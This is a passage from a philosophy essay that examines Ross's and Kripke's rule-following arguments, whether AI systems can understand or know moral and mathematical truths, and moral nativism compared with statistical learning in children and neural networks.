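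Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what Anna meant. Ross's narrower conclusion is only about physical things. One of his alternatives to addition gives the ordinary sum up to a limit of 10^40 years and one more than the sum beyond it. A calculator will be gone long before its outputs could show which of the two functions it computes. Even an endless series of outputs might not show this, because two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones.

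Kripke points out that an output is a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is supposed to be running. So we can't call a calculator broken for printing 5 for 68 + 57 without assuming that it was supposed to add, which is what we were trying to find out. We could ask the programmer, but then we would be relying on what a person had in mind. Ross concludes that the calculator, which "adds the way puppets walk," doesn't really add.

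For the first premise, Ross argues that people really do add. When someone squares 4, she gets 16 by doing something that would have squared any other number put in its place. The point matters most in logic. Modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q", is valid because it can never lead from truths to a falsehood. If there were no fact about whether Anna was using modus ponens or some rule that agrees with it today and goes wrong next year, there would be no fact about whether her reasoning was valid.

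### What a machine would do, and how it does it

Many physicalists reply that the second premise overlooks most of the physical facts. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. A calculator that has never computed 68 + 57 may still be disposed to print 125, and that disposition is a physical fact about it. On a dispositional account, which rule a person or machine follows depends on what they would do in cases that haven't come up.

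The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the main difficulties. Some numbers are so long that Anna would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without becoming a different sort of glass, whereas Anna would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she has the ability to be world champion now.

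Mistakes are a problem too. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say she is wrong, but if what she means by "plus" is determined only by how she is disposed to answer, then 28 is right.

A functional account handles both problems better because it is based on how the system gets its answers. Suppose a calculator adds in columns. For 68 + 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, which makes 125. To compute quus, it would need an extra part that compares each number with 57, and an engineer could open the case and see that it has no such part. The same routine works for numbers of any length, so the machine fails on very long ones only because it runs out of memory. If a worn contact makes it drop the carry, the engineer can identify the contact as the cause of the error.

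This seems a good answer to the simple version of quus. But Ross had considered functional accounts, and argued that rival functions fit any series of physical states equally well. Someone could describe the same calculator as a defective quus machine, built without its comparing part. That description is perverse, but the physicalist needs to explain what makes it false. Brian Leftow suggested that the brain's surroundings might help settle what the brain alone doesn't. Feser replies that the brain and its surroundings together are like a larger machine, which raises the same question.

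Another suggestion is that history determines what a thought means. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, so a heart that stops has malfunctioned, even without a designer. Feser doubts that this approach works for thoughts, and borrows an example from Hilary Putnam. Suppose dogs evolved a brain state that helps them get meat. A dog is just as content with vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes like meat, so natural selection doesn't determine whether the state represents meat or anything with that look, smell and taste. Training a language model has the same limitation. If all the training sums use numbers below 57, training rewards plus and quus equally.

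Peter Dillard, a critic of Ross, gave a different reply, using the example of "schmitosis", a process that matches ordinary cell division for a huge number of divisions and then produces a different set of chromosomes. Everything a cell has done so far fits both, but nobody concludes that cell division is immaterial. Dillard suggests that meaning could likewise be physical even if it doesn't reduce to simpler physical facts. In *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, Feser (2017) answers that the cases aren't parallel, since cell division has no meaning. But Feser also accepts that dogs, trees and even water are entirely material, though they have features that don't reduce to those of their parts. So it is hard to see why a living brain couldn't have irreducible meanings and also be entirely material. If it could, Ross's second premise would be false, even though Kripke's sceptic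 had shown that meaning doesn't reduce to anything else.

### Whether people are any better off

Kripke's sceptic was asking about a person, so a physicalist can accept that calculators don't determinately add and say the same of people. Feser lists Bernard Williams and Daniel Dennett among those who essentially take this view. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes how ordinary life might continue even so. Someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who is inclined to count as she does, and she can find one whether or not there is a further fact about what either of them means by "five". *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* similarly argues that if words had no standards of correct use, people could still communicate because they share dispositions to use words in the same way.

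Ross thinks this reply would make us give up far too much. To deny that people add, a sceptic must have addition in mind rather than quaddition, since otherwise she would be denying no definite claim. But then at least one of her thoughts is determinate. And if nobody ever really uses modus ponens, none of the sceptic's own arguments is valid. This defence has support from philosophers who don't share Ross's conclusion. Kripke called the idea that all meaning vanishes self-defeating, and Boghossian and others have argued that theories denying there are facts about meaning end up presupposing some. So the first premise looks fairly strong, at least for arithmetic and logic.

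But the first premise doesn't show that an immaterial mind would help. Boghossian noted that the sceptic's argument depends only on what it takes to have a meaning, so it should apply to "anything said to possess content". Suppose Anna has a soul that is in a certain state whenever she thinks "plus". We can still ask what makes this a state of meaning plus and not quus, and saying that the state isn't physical doesn't answer that. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that nothing further explains. He found it mysterious, because a finite mind would have to contain something that settles infinitely many cases.

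Feser answers that this objection treats a thought as separable from its meaning. An ink mark such as "+" is separable in this way, since it could have meant something else or nothing. But medieval philosophers and their successors also recognised "formal signs", which have no nature apart from what they mean, and a concept is one of these. If the concept of addition needed a second sign to give it meaning, the second would need a third, and so on forever, so some signs must just be their meanings.

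Formal signs would stop the sceptic's questions because they make meaning basic, but a physicalist could also make meaning basic. Feser would presumably say that a brain state can't be a formal sign, because a chemist can describe it completely without mentioning what it means. But the dispute is about whether that description is complete, so the argument has made little progress.

The argument is also weaker for morality than for mathematics. Ross believed that all thinking is determinate, but admitted that this is harder to argue convincingly outside logic and mathematics. People can use the word "cruel" well without having decided whether it covers keeping a parrot alone in a cage. If their thoughts about cruelty are slightly indeterminate, Ross's argument gives no reason to think they are immaterial.

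### From immaterial objects to immaterial people

Ross concluded that some thinking isn't wholly physical, but allowed that it might have a physical medium. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist whom Ross taught, wants to show that the thinker isn't physical either. Bringsjord and a colleague give the full argument in a chapter of the 2023 book *Minding the Brain*, and Bringsjord has explained it in a series of podcast interviews.

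In Mind Matters' *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism* (2025), Bringsjord starts by asking a young granddaughter where the number four is. She can point to the numeral in her book, but she could have written four strokes instead, so the number can't be that particular mark.

In Mind Matters' *The Non-Physical Nature of Being* (2024), Bringsjord makes the same point with QuickSort, a method for sorting a list. It picks one item, moves the smaller items in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then does the same to each group. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, it might pick 5 and get 2, 1, 5, 8, then pick 2 and get 1, 2, 5, 8. If two students and a professor each write the method down, they will probably write three different things, yet they all understand QuickSort. QuickSort therefore can't be any one of the three pieces of writing, and Bringsjord infers that it is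 a single thing outside space and time.

One could reply that the three of them share an ability. Two cyclists can both ride a bicycle, and nobody explains this by connecting each of them to an abstract object called Cycling. Perhaps understanding QuickSort is being able to sort lists that way, recognise other versions of the method and spot mistakes in them. Bringsjord thinks that anyone who rejects abstract objects has to treat mathematics as a game with made-up rules, which most pure mathematicians would dislike. The reply doesn't require that, because it is only about what understanding is and leaves open what makes mathematics true.

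Even if QuickSort is non-physical, it doesn't follow that the students are. Someone can think about a red sports car without having a red thought. Robert Pasnau calls this sort of mistake the content fallacy, and accuses Aquinas of it. Feser replies that Ross and Aquinas argue from a feature of thought itself, such as being determinate, which they say nothing physical has. They don't infer that thought is immaterial just because its objects are.

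Bringsjord instead fills the gap with John Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in Chinese questions, which look like squiggles to him. He uses the book to choose which squiggles to pass back, and these are good answers. Readers outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle is doing what a computer does and understands none of it. So manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. People do understand QuickSort, and Bringsjord concludes that they can't be things that merely manipulate symbols. Leibniz similarly imagined a machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another but nothing that looked like a perception.

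A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

But Searle's argument doesn't establish Bringsjord's conclusion. Searle thought that the biology of the brain produces understanding. On that view, the Chinese room shows that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but the human brain does more than run a program and could be entirely physical. Bringsjord fairly objects that this explains little, but the same objection applies equally to the claim that a non-physical person does the understanding. The mill argument is also weaker than it seems. A visitor to an enlarged kettle would see molecules moving faster and faster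 and might well report that there was no heat in it, even though heat consists of that motion. A visitor to the mill could miss understanding in the same way.

### Menuge on insight

Angus Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, applies arguments of this kind to language models. Menuge grants that a model can learn modus ponens from examples, and may even be able to check other reasoning against it. But Menuge argues that the model lacks insight, defined as understanding why something is true. A driver who passes burning cars on a motorway knows that there has been an accident, but gains insight into it only after learning that a fuel tanker overturned. Similarly, logic students can often use modus ponens before they see why it never fails.

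Menuge offers several reasons for thinking that a model never gets further than this. One is that bad data would have taught it bad logic, though the same worry applies to any learner with bad teachers. Another is that the model works only on strings of characters, as Searle does in his Chinese room thought experiment. A third is that what the model has learned is easy to undo. A student who has followed a proof that modus ponens is sound won't give up the rule after months of reading fallacies, but retraining a model on enough fallacies will make it stop using the rule.

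The last comparison doesn't seem fair. Retraining changes the model's weights, which is more like altering the student's brain than giving her bad books. Feser quotes Aquinas as saying that injury to a bodily organ can stop someone from understanding things she used to know, and defenders of the soul have always accepted this without inferring that she never understood them. A closer parallel to the bad books would be to show a model fallacious arguments in a conversation, with its weights fixed, and see whether it gives up the rule.

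Menuge also argues that a physical system can only learn rules of thumb. However many good inferences it has met, its experience can't show that modus ponens must hold in every possible case. Kant made the same point about experience in general. But nobody proves modus ponens by collecting examples. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So there are four cases to check:

| P | Q | If P then Q |
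|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

"P" and "if P then Q" are both true only in the first row, and Q is true there as well. The third row shows why P doesn't follow from "if P then Q" and Q. The four rows cover every pair of statements, and a very simple machine can go through them. Menuge would say that the machine doesn't see that the rows cover everything. He may be right, but the finite number of examples it has met can't be the reason, because the student has met only a finite number too.

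Menuge's most general argument is that propositions, numbers and logical relations are not in space or time, so a computer or a brain can't interact with them. Since people do know about them, Menuge concludes that people must have souls, which can inspect universal concepts by a "direct, non-sensory form of perception".

This argument tries to answer the reliability challenge by appealing to the soul. But abstract objects are supposed to have no effects on anything, including souls. If the number 28 does affect Anna's soul, we would need a new reason to think that it couldn't affect her brain. If it doesn't, the soul's "perception" of the number needs the same explanation that Benacerraf asked for in Gödel's case. A soul and a number might both be outside space, but that similarity wouldn't explain how the soul knows about the number.

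Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas have a better answer, because they think triangularity exists in triangular things, not in a separate realm, and that the intellect abstracts it from the triangles people see. Pat Flynn, who interviewed Bringsjord, explained this in Aquinas's terms, saying that the same form can exist in matter, as a particular triangle, and in the intellect, without matter. On this account, the causal explanation of how people know about triangularity starts with ordinary eyesight, so nobody has to make contact with anything outside the world.

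An immaterial intellect still leaves a lot unexplained. Ross and Feser both say that physical things only approximate perfect figures, so the intellect has to form the idea of an exact triangle from inexact ones. A physicalist faces much the same task in explaining how a brain forms the idea. Ross wrote in a footnote that no known science can explain how this abstraction could happen. It is also unclear what visible thing could have the form of an enormous infinite set.

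### Right answers and understanding

A system can reliably give right answers without understanding them. Ross accepts that a calculator may get its sums right more reliably than people do, and denies only that it is adding. Likewise, if an AI system's verdicts about promises and cruelty were reliably right, people with good reason to trust it could learn moral truths from it, as they learn lithium's atomic number from a textbook, which has no understanding either. It is harder to say whether the system itself would know any moral truths. Knowledge normally requires belief, and if Ross is right, nothing in the system is determinate enough to be the belief that cruelty is wrong.

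Quus has a practical counterpart, since two models that fit the same labels can differ on a new case. But that problem comes from missing evidence. Each model would give a definite output for the new case, and the developers can find out what it is by running the model. Ross's problem would remain even after they had tested every case the machine could handle.

Some of the claims in these arguments can be tested. In 2024, Bringsjord said that systems like GPT-4 fail whenever reasoning has to be precise and formal, and counted this as empirical support for Searle. That claim is now false of AI in general, since AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026 and computers checked some of the proofs step by step.

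Menuge's claim about creativity is also partly testable. Menuge thinks that models can only recombine what people have already made, whereas people sometimes leap to a concept with no precedent. The examples include Leonardo's flying machine, Turing's universal computer and Gödel's discovery that statements about what is provable in arithmetic can be expressed within arithmetic. If the claim means that AI will not make important discoveries that experts had missed, the proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it. If it means only that someone could trace every AI discovery back to human ideas, it may be true, but so could many human discoveries be traced back. Leonardo's leap sounds like a recombination, since Menuge describes it as noticing that there were flying creatures and there were machines, so perhaps there could be flying machines.

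Menuge also says that whenever a model seems to produce something radically new, the novelty will turn out to come from a creative human. Deciding this in advance makes the claim impossible to refute. As evidence, Menuge cites "model collapse". In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own output, and by the ninth generation a passage about English architecture was full of references to jackrabbits. This shows that training a model on its own unchecked output degrades it, but the experiment didn't test what a model can do when something outside it, such as a proof checker, rejects its mistakes.

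Other claims can't be tested. Menuge argues that people can notice they are stuck in a loop and stop, while a machine needs outside help. Menuge acknowledges that a programmer could add a part that detects some endless loops, but counts the result as a different machine. By that standard, no machine could pass a test of this ability, whatever it did. Ross's premises can't be tested either, because a list of correct answers, however long, can't show that a machine is adding.

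Flynn went further in the 2024 interviews, saying that if machines did turn out to understand, it would mean that matter had become complex enough to take on a new form, and the same arguments would then apply to the machines. Bringsjord agreed, although neither expects this to happen. On this view, nothing a machine does could refute the argument. But if a sufficiently complex machine could come to have an immaterial mind, then the claim that only immaterial minds know abstract truths gives no reason to think that machines can't know them.

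## Whether moral and mathematical knowledge must be innate

Someone who thinks the mind is just the brain may still expect machines to fail to learn moral and mathematical facts. Evolution shaped the brains that babies are born with, whereas a neural network usually starts training with random weights. If people are born with the beginnings of morality and mathematics, a machine might lack something that human judgments could not supply.

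Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean simply "unlearned". One creature may be able to learn what another knows innately. A young cuckoo finds its way to Africa without ever meeting its parents, and a birdwatcher can learn the route from a map. So even if people have innate moral or mathematical knowledge, machines might still be able to learn it. To rule that out, a nativist (someone who believes in innate knowledge) has to show that the knowledge can't be learned at all.

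### An untaught boy and a block of marble

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates gets him to work out that this makes sixteen square feet, not eight. The boy then tries three feet, finds that this makes nine, and admits that he doesn't know.

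Socrates now puts four of the original squares together to make a large one, and draws a diagonal across each so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts one of the original squares into two halves of two square feet each. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. The side they were looking for is therefore the diagonal of the original square. Since nobody taught the boy geometry, Socrates concludes that the boy's soul had the knowledge before he was born, and that what we call learning is recollection.

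Socrates draws the diagonals himself, and the boy does little after that except agree and count, but he isn't just taking Socrates's word for it. He can count, multiply small numbers and recognise a half, which is enough for him to check a construction he would probably never have thought of. Checking it requires those abilities, but not a memory of the theorem. The boy also came up with two wrong answers himself, so coming up with an answer isn't a sign that he recollected it.

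G. W. Leibniz made a better argument in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (1704), his reply to John Locke, who thought that the mind starts out blank and gets all its contents from experience. Leibniz argued, as Menuge does about modus ponens, that no number of instances can show that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to think that this happens everywhere, because it doesn't near the North Pole. Arithmetic and geometry contain truths that hold without exception, and Leibniz thought that logic and ethics do too. He inferred that the proof of these truths has to come from inside us.

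Leibniz accepted that we would never think of such truths without the senses, but he held that the senses prompt them and don't prove them. This seems right about proof, but what justifies a belief is a separate matter from where it came from. A student can learn from a teacher how to prove that no fraction equals the square root of 2. Her proof doesn't rest on instances, although she got every step of it from someone else. She needed some ability to follow reasoning before anyone could teach her, and part of that ability was probably unlearned, but being able to follow a proof is much less than already knowing what it proves.

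Leibniz sometimes claimed only something like this. He compared the mind to a block of marble with veins that mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor would still have to work hard to uncover the figure, but the block is better suited to that shape than to any other, so Hercules is in a way innate in it. On this picture, innate truths are inclinations rather than thoughts people are already having.

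### Moral grammar

Modern nativists about morality mostly take their model from linguistics. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) recount how Noam Chomsky challenged the once common view that children learn language by simple stimulus and response. He argued that an innate faculty guides children, so they can learn to speak without lessons and even from poor examples. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) proposes that people have a similar faculty for morality and argues that the evidence gives this at least modest support.

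John Mikhail's case has two parts. Mark Phelan sets out the first in a review of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition*. People can judge an unlimited number of new acts. Their minds are finite, so they can't store a verdict for each act and must work verdicts out from a limited set of rules and concepts, which Mikhail calls a moral grammar. People use this grammar without being aware of it, and the principles they give to explain their verdicts often don't fit those verdicts.

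Mikhail tries to discover the rules behind people's moral judgments from cases in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. In one case, Ian pushes a large man off a footbridge into the train's path, which stops the train and kills the man. Only 10 per cent of participants thought this was permissible. In another, Hank throws a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it kills one man, and most participants thought this was permissible. Mikhail explains the difference with two rules. One forbids intentional battery, roughly harmful contact that the victim hasn't agreed to. The other, the principle of double effect, can permit a harm that is a side effect of doing something good, if the good is greater and there is no better option. Ian uses the man's body to stop the train, while the death Hank causes is a side effect, because his plan would have worked even if the side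 track had been empty.

Phelan finds a worse fit in closer cases. Ned sends the train onto a loop of track where a heavy man's body will slow it down, and 48 per cent of respondents said he may do this. Oscar does the same, except that a large object behind the man slows the train, and 62 per cent said he may. Mikhail takes the majority view in each case and concludes that Ned acts wrongly and Oscar doesn't, as double effect implies. But these responses look more like answers to a disputed question than judgments of grammar, because speakers of a language agree almost completely about which sentences are grammatical.

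Even if people do have a moral grammar, they might have learned it. Adults who took up French at school also produce sentences they have never heard before, using rules that they learned. So the second part of Mikhail's case, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, has to do most of the work. Applied to morality, the general version in *Origins of Moral Psychology*, an appendix to a set of lecture notes, goes roughly like this:

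1. Children come to draw some moral distinction.
2. To learn it from data alone, they would need certain crucial evidence.
3. They don't get that evidence.
4. So they don't learn it from data alone, and something innate prepares them to learn it.

Young children do draw some fine distinctions. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) report that carefully controlled studies have found that children as young as three consider intentions when judging what someone did. Adults don't seem to teach them much of this, and hardly any parent explains the difference between a means and a side effect. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and children which suggests that young children rarely receive explicit instruction in moral rules and mostly hear "no!" or "don't!".

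The second step is hard to establish because nobody can say that the evidence is too poor without knowing how much evidence a good learner would need. According to *Origins of Moral Psychology*, two linguists who reviewed arguments of this kind in 2002 found no good examples even for language, and only one has turned up since. Phelan complains that Mikhail's book doesn't assess the moral version of the argument at all.

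### How a few examples can be enough

In *Rational rules* (2021), Shaun Nichols tries to show that children have all the evidence they need to learn moral rules. He explains several features of those rules by general-purpose statistical learning, relying mainly on the size principle. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues had already offered this principle as an alternative to an innate moral grammar.

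Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, explains it with Nichols's example of a die. Someone rolls a die that has either four or eight sides and gets 1, 4, 1 and 2. Either die could give these rolls, but the chance of this sequence is (1/4)^4 with the four-sided die and (1/8)^4 with the eight-sided one, so the rolls favour the four-sided die by 16 to 1. If the die had eight sides, it would be a surprising coincidence that no roll was above 4.

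Suppose a child is learning a rule about other people's toys. A narrow rule forbids four kinds of act, all of them ways of damaging a toy. A wide rule forbids these and also four ways of letting a toy get damaged, such as leaving it out in the rain. The child sees adults object to five violations, all of them cases of damaging a toy. If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the chance of those five is (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024, under the narrow rule and (1/8)^5, or 1 in 32,768, under the wide rule. The five examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1, although nobody has told the child that letting a toy get damaged is all right.

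Nichols explains the principle of double effect in the same way. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) contrasts making a classmate cry to create a diversion with setting off a fire alarm and making the classmate cry as a side effect. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. If every violation a child hears about was intended, the size principle favours a rule that prohibits only intended harm.

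This reasoning assumes that the child already has the two rules in mind as candidates, and so already has concepts such as agent, intention and cause. The size principle doesn't explain where those concepts come from. The result also depends on how likely the child thought each rule was beforehand. If the child started out thinking the wide rule ten times as likely as the narrow one, the five examples would leave the narrow rule ahead by only 3.2 to 1.

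The calculation also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of everything the rule forbids. Adults probably notice a child who breaks a toy much more often than a child who leaves one in the rain. If they comment only on breakages, five comments about breakages are equally likely under either rule, so the odds don't change. An AI system that learns from text has a similar problem, because people write more about some kinds of wrongdoing than others.

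Partington and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They showed 480 adults an island with two groups of cartoon creatures, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore, for example, a ribbon. The adults then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as rule-breakers. When the rule-breakers' group made up 20 per cent of the islanders, 28 per cent of the adults applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group. That share rose to 39 per cent when the rule-breakers' group made up half of the islanders, and to 48 per cent when it made up 80 per cent. The size principle predicts a change in this direction, because four rule-breakers all from a small minority would be a striking coincidence if the rule covered everyone.

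But they changed less than it predicts. If the rule covered everyone and the examples were independent random draws, the chance that all four would come from a 20 per cent minority is (1/5)^4, or 1 in 625. Someone who began with an open mind should have been almost sure that the rule applied only to that group. Partington and colleagues also compared people with a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities strictly by the evidence, and found that people extended rules to everyone more often than the model did. In a second study with 120 children, those aged seven and eight used the statistics, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everybody.

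Fu goes further and argues that people are not Bayesian learners. After reading about a woman called Linda who was politically active as a student, many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also often defend moral beliefs that are part of their identity when they see evidence against them. And if children can't use the statistics before the age of seven, it is hard to see how statistics could explain what they understand at three.

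The last objection is the most damaging to Nichols's account of how children learn, though a task about ribbons on an island may be a poor test of how a five-year-old learns not to hit people. The Linda problem seems less relevant, because people can be bad at explicit questions about probability and still pick up patterns without noticing. But an AI system doesn't have to learn as children do. For machines, it matters whether the examples contain enough information for some learner to find the rule, and Nichols gives good reason to think they often do, at least for the distinctions he discusses.

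A more serious limit, Joshua May points out, is that the child's evidence is mostly what adults treat as a violation, which may not be a good guide to what is wrong. A perfect Bayesian child in a slave-owning family could learn the family's rules and still not learn that slavery is wrong. May also doubts that people usually change their moral views through this kind of statistical learning. Attitudes to gay people in the United States improved across many age groups and religious denominations, and May suggests that people found they loved and respected a gay relative or friend and couldn't reconcile this with their general view of gay people.

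### What babies can do

If an ability appears before a child has had much chance to learn it, that is some evidence that it is innate. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. In some scenes another shape pushed it up, and in others a different shape pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the babies the two shapes that had done the pushing, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies showed no such preference when the climber was a lifeless object. Hamlin later concluded that at least some aspects of human morality are innate.

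A much larger study did not find the effect. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the result from ManyBabies, a project in which laboratories jointly repeat well-known infant experiments. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and 567 gave usable data. Of those who saw a climber, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. Of those who saw a lifeless object, 55.9 per cent chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. The laboratories used videos, whereas the babies in 2007 watched live puppets, which may have affected the results. Even so, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the original result of 26 out of 28.

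Even a solid preference for helpers would not have shown that infants have innate moral knowledge. A six-month-old has been fed and comforted since birth, and may have learned from this that helpful characters are good to have around. An infant could also reach for the helper without judging that the other character did something wrong.

The evidence for an early sense of number is stronger. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed babies pictures of 8 dots until they lost interest. The babies then looked longer at pictures of 16 dots than at new pictures of 8, even though the experimenters had controlled for features such as the size and spacing of the dots. The babies didn't distinguish 8 dots from 12. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, found that babies a few days old who heard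 strings of 4 or 12 syllables looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects.

These babies are sensitive to rough quantity without being taught. But telling 8 dots from 16 is not the same as knowing that 8 is even, and a sense too imprecise to distinguish 8 from 12 can't be the only source of exact arithmetic.

An experiment on artificial networks also suggests that a sense of number might not require much to be built in. *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021) tested an image-recognition network with random weights and no training. Some of its units still responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, even when the dots changed in size and arrangement. Other units respond steadily more or steadily less as the number of dots goes up, and a later unit that adds up signals from both kinds can respond most to a number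 in between. The network could be used to judge which of two pictures had more dots only after the researchers trained a simple classifier on these responses. The sensitivity to number was unlearned, but it was a by-product of the wiring, and nobody had stored any facts about numbers in the network.

### Every learner needs a bias

Nativists are right that a completely blank learner would learn nothing. David Wolpert (1996) proved a version of this, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose a learner has seen many acts labeled "acceptable" or "wrong", and two acts remain. If the four ways to label them are equally likely whatever the earlier labels were, any pair of guesses will get both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, which averages one out of two, the same as flipping a coin. However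 many acts remain, no method of learning beats any other on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over every way the labels could go.

Learning works in practice because some possibilities are more likely than others, and because learners expect some patterns more than others. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another that fits the same data. For example, a child who has added only small numbers shows such a bias by carrying on with plus rather than quus, which fits those sums just as well. A child who follows the size principle also has an inductive bias.

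Some biases are learned. People who see one person break a new rule by doing something tend to assume that the rule forbids only doing it, and not letting it happen. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that they assume this because most of the rules they already know forbid only actions. Similarly, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found that each bag held only one colour will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. But she needed some bias to learn this from the earlier bags. Carruthers writes that "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn," and empiricists, who think that knowledge comes from experience, agree. Carruthers thinks the real dispute is about whether people have a few general ways of learning or many special ones for particular subjects.

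Whether an unlearned bias amounts to innate knowledge depends partly on how broadly we use the word "knowledge". Leibniz said that a disposition towards a truth is enough to make it innate, but a "naked faculty" that could take in anything is not. A strong bias towards true generalisations might meet that standard. Carruthers follows the custom in cognitive science of using "knowledge" for any belief-like state, true or false. In that sense, people could have innate moral "knowledge" that was mistaken, such as a tendency to think that outsiders matter less.

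In the stricter sense that matters here, most biases are not knowledge of facts. The size principle leads a child to think that eating pork is wrong if the adults around her forbid it, but not otherwise, so the principle itself contains no view about pork. Other biases do seem to have information built into them. A desert ant searching for food wanders about, then heads straight back to its nest. Carruthers explains that the ant tracks its direction by the sun, estimates its distance from its steps, and combines the two as it goes. It has to find out where the food is, but it doesn't have to learn how to combine distances and directions. That method works because of a truth of geometry, although few people would say that the ant knows any geometry.

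Moral nativists could claim that people have something like the ant's mechanism for morality, but they would then have to explain why it leads to the truth. Benacerraf's causal condition doesn't cover innate knowledge, but Field's challenge does, since nativists must still explain why inborn beliefs match facts that have no effects. Saying that the beliefs came from evolution isn't enough by itself, since Street used their evolutionary origin as a reason to doubt them. So innateness may explain why people have certain moral beliefs without giving any more reason to count those beliefs as knowledge.

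### What a neural network starts with

In 2018 the University of Houston reported that its philosopher Cameron Buckner saw deep convolutional networks, then the leading image-recognition systems, as support for empiricism. These networks learn to recognise a chair from the front, from behind and from above, although it looks quite different from each angle. Buckner argued that this shows how a mind could abstract a general idea from experience, which Locke had assumed but couldn't explain.

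Those networks did start with some built-in structure, though. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so if it learns to detect something in one corner, it can detect it in the others. Its designers in effect built in the assumption that what an object is doesn't depend on where it is in the image. This assumption helps the network learn to recognize chairs, but it contains no information about chairs themselves.

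Networks also have biases that nobody designed. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. It could compute any of 2^128 functions. When its weights were set at random, the same simple functions came up again and again, though repeats would almost never occur if every function were equally likely. This suggests that a network will tend to find a simple pattern if one fits its training data.

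A preference for simple patterns can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. Suppose a network learns from labelled stories, and every story with a knife in it describes something wrong. The rule "anything involving a knife is wrong" is simpler than "harming someone without a good reason is wrong", and a network that learned the simpler rule would classify surgery as wrong. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) found a real case in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. When they showed pictures of a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, people mostly saw a cat and the networks mostly classified it as an elephant. But when they trained a network on pictures in which texture didn't indicate what the object was, it relied on shape much more. So developers can change at least some of a network's biases by changing its training data.

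The poverty of the stimulus is also much less of a problem for a language model than for a child. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. May suggests that it might count against Nichols if AI systems couldn't learn moral rules under the same conditions as children. But a model that learns them from 15 trillion tokens has had far more data than a child, so its success wouldn't show that children learn them without innate help.

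The people who wrote that text also had whatever innate dispositions humans have. If people are born inclined to treat intended harm as worse than accidental harm, that inclination affects millions of the verdicts, excuses and apologies they write. A model can then learn the distinction from those examples, even though its starting weights did not favour it. It will also learn people's inborn mistakes this way, and nothing in the examples marks them as mistakes.

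## Moral facts as natural patterns, and whether such patterns can be learned

Naturalists reject the assumption that caused much of the difficulty so far, which is that moral facts cause nothing. If wrongness is a natural property, like infectiousness, it can affect what people notice and write, and a machine trained on their writing might learn to recognise it. But naturalists must also say which natural property a word like "good" names, and what connects the word to that property. Richard Boyd and Frank Jackson gave two well-known answers, and a learner would have a different task under each.

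### Goodness as a cluster of human needs

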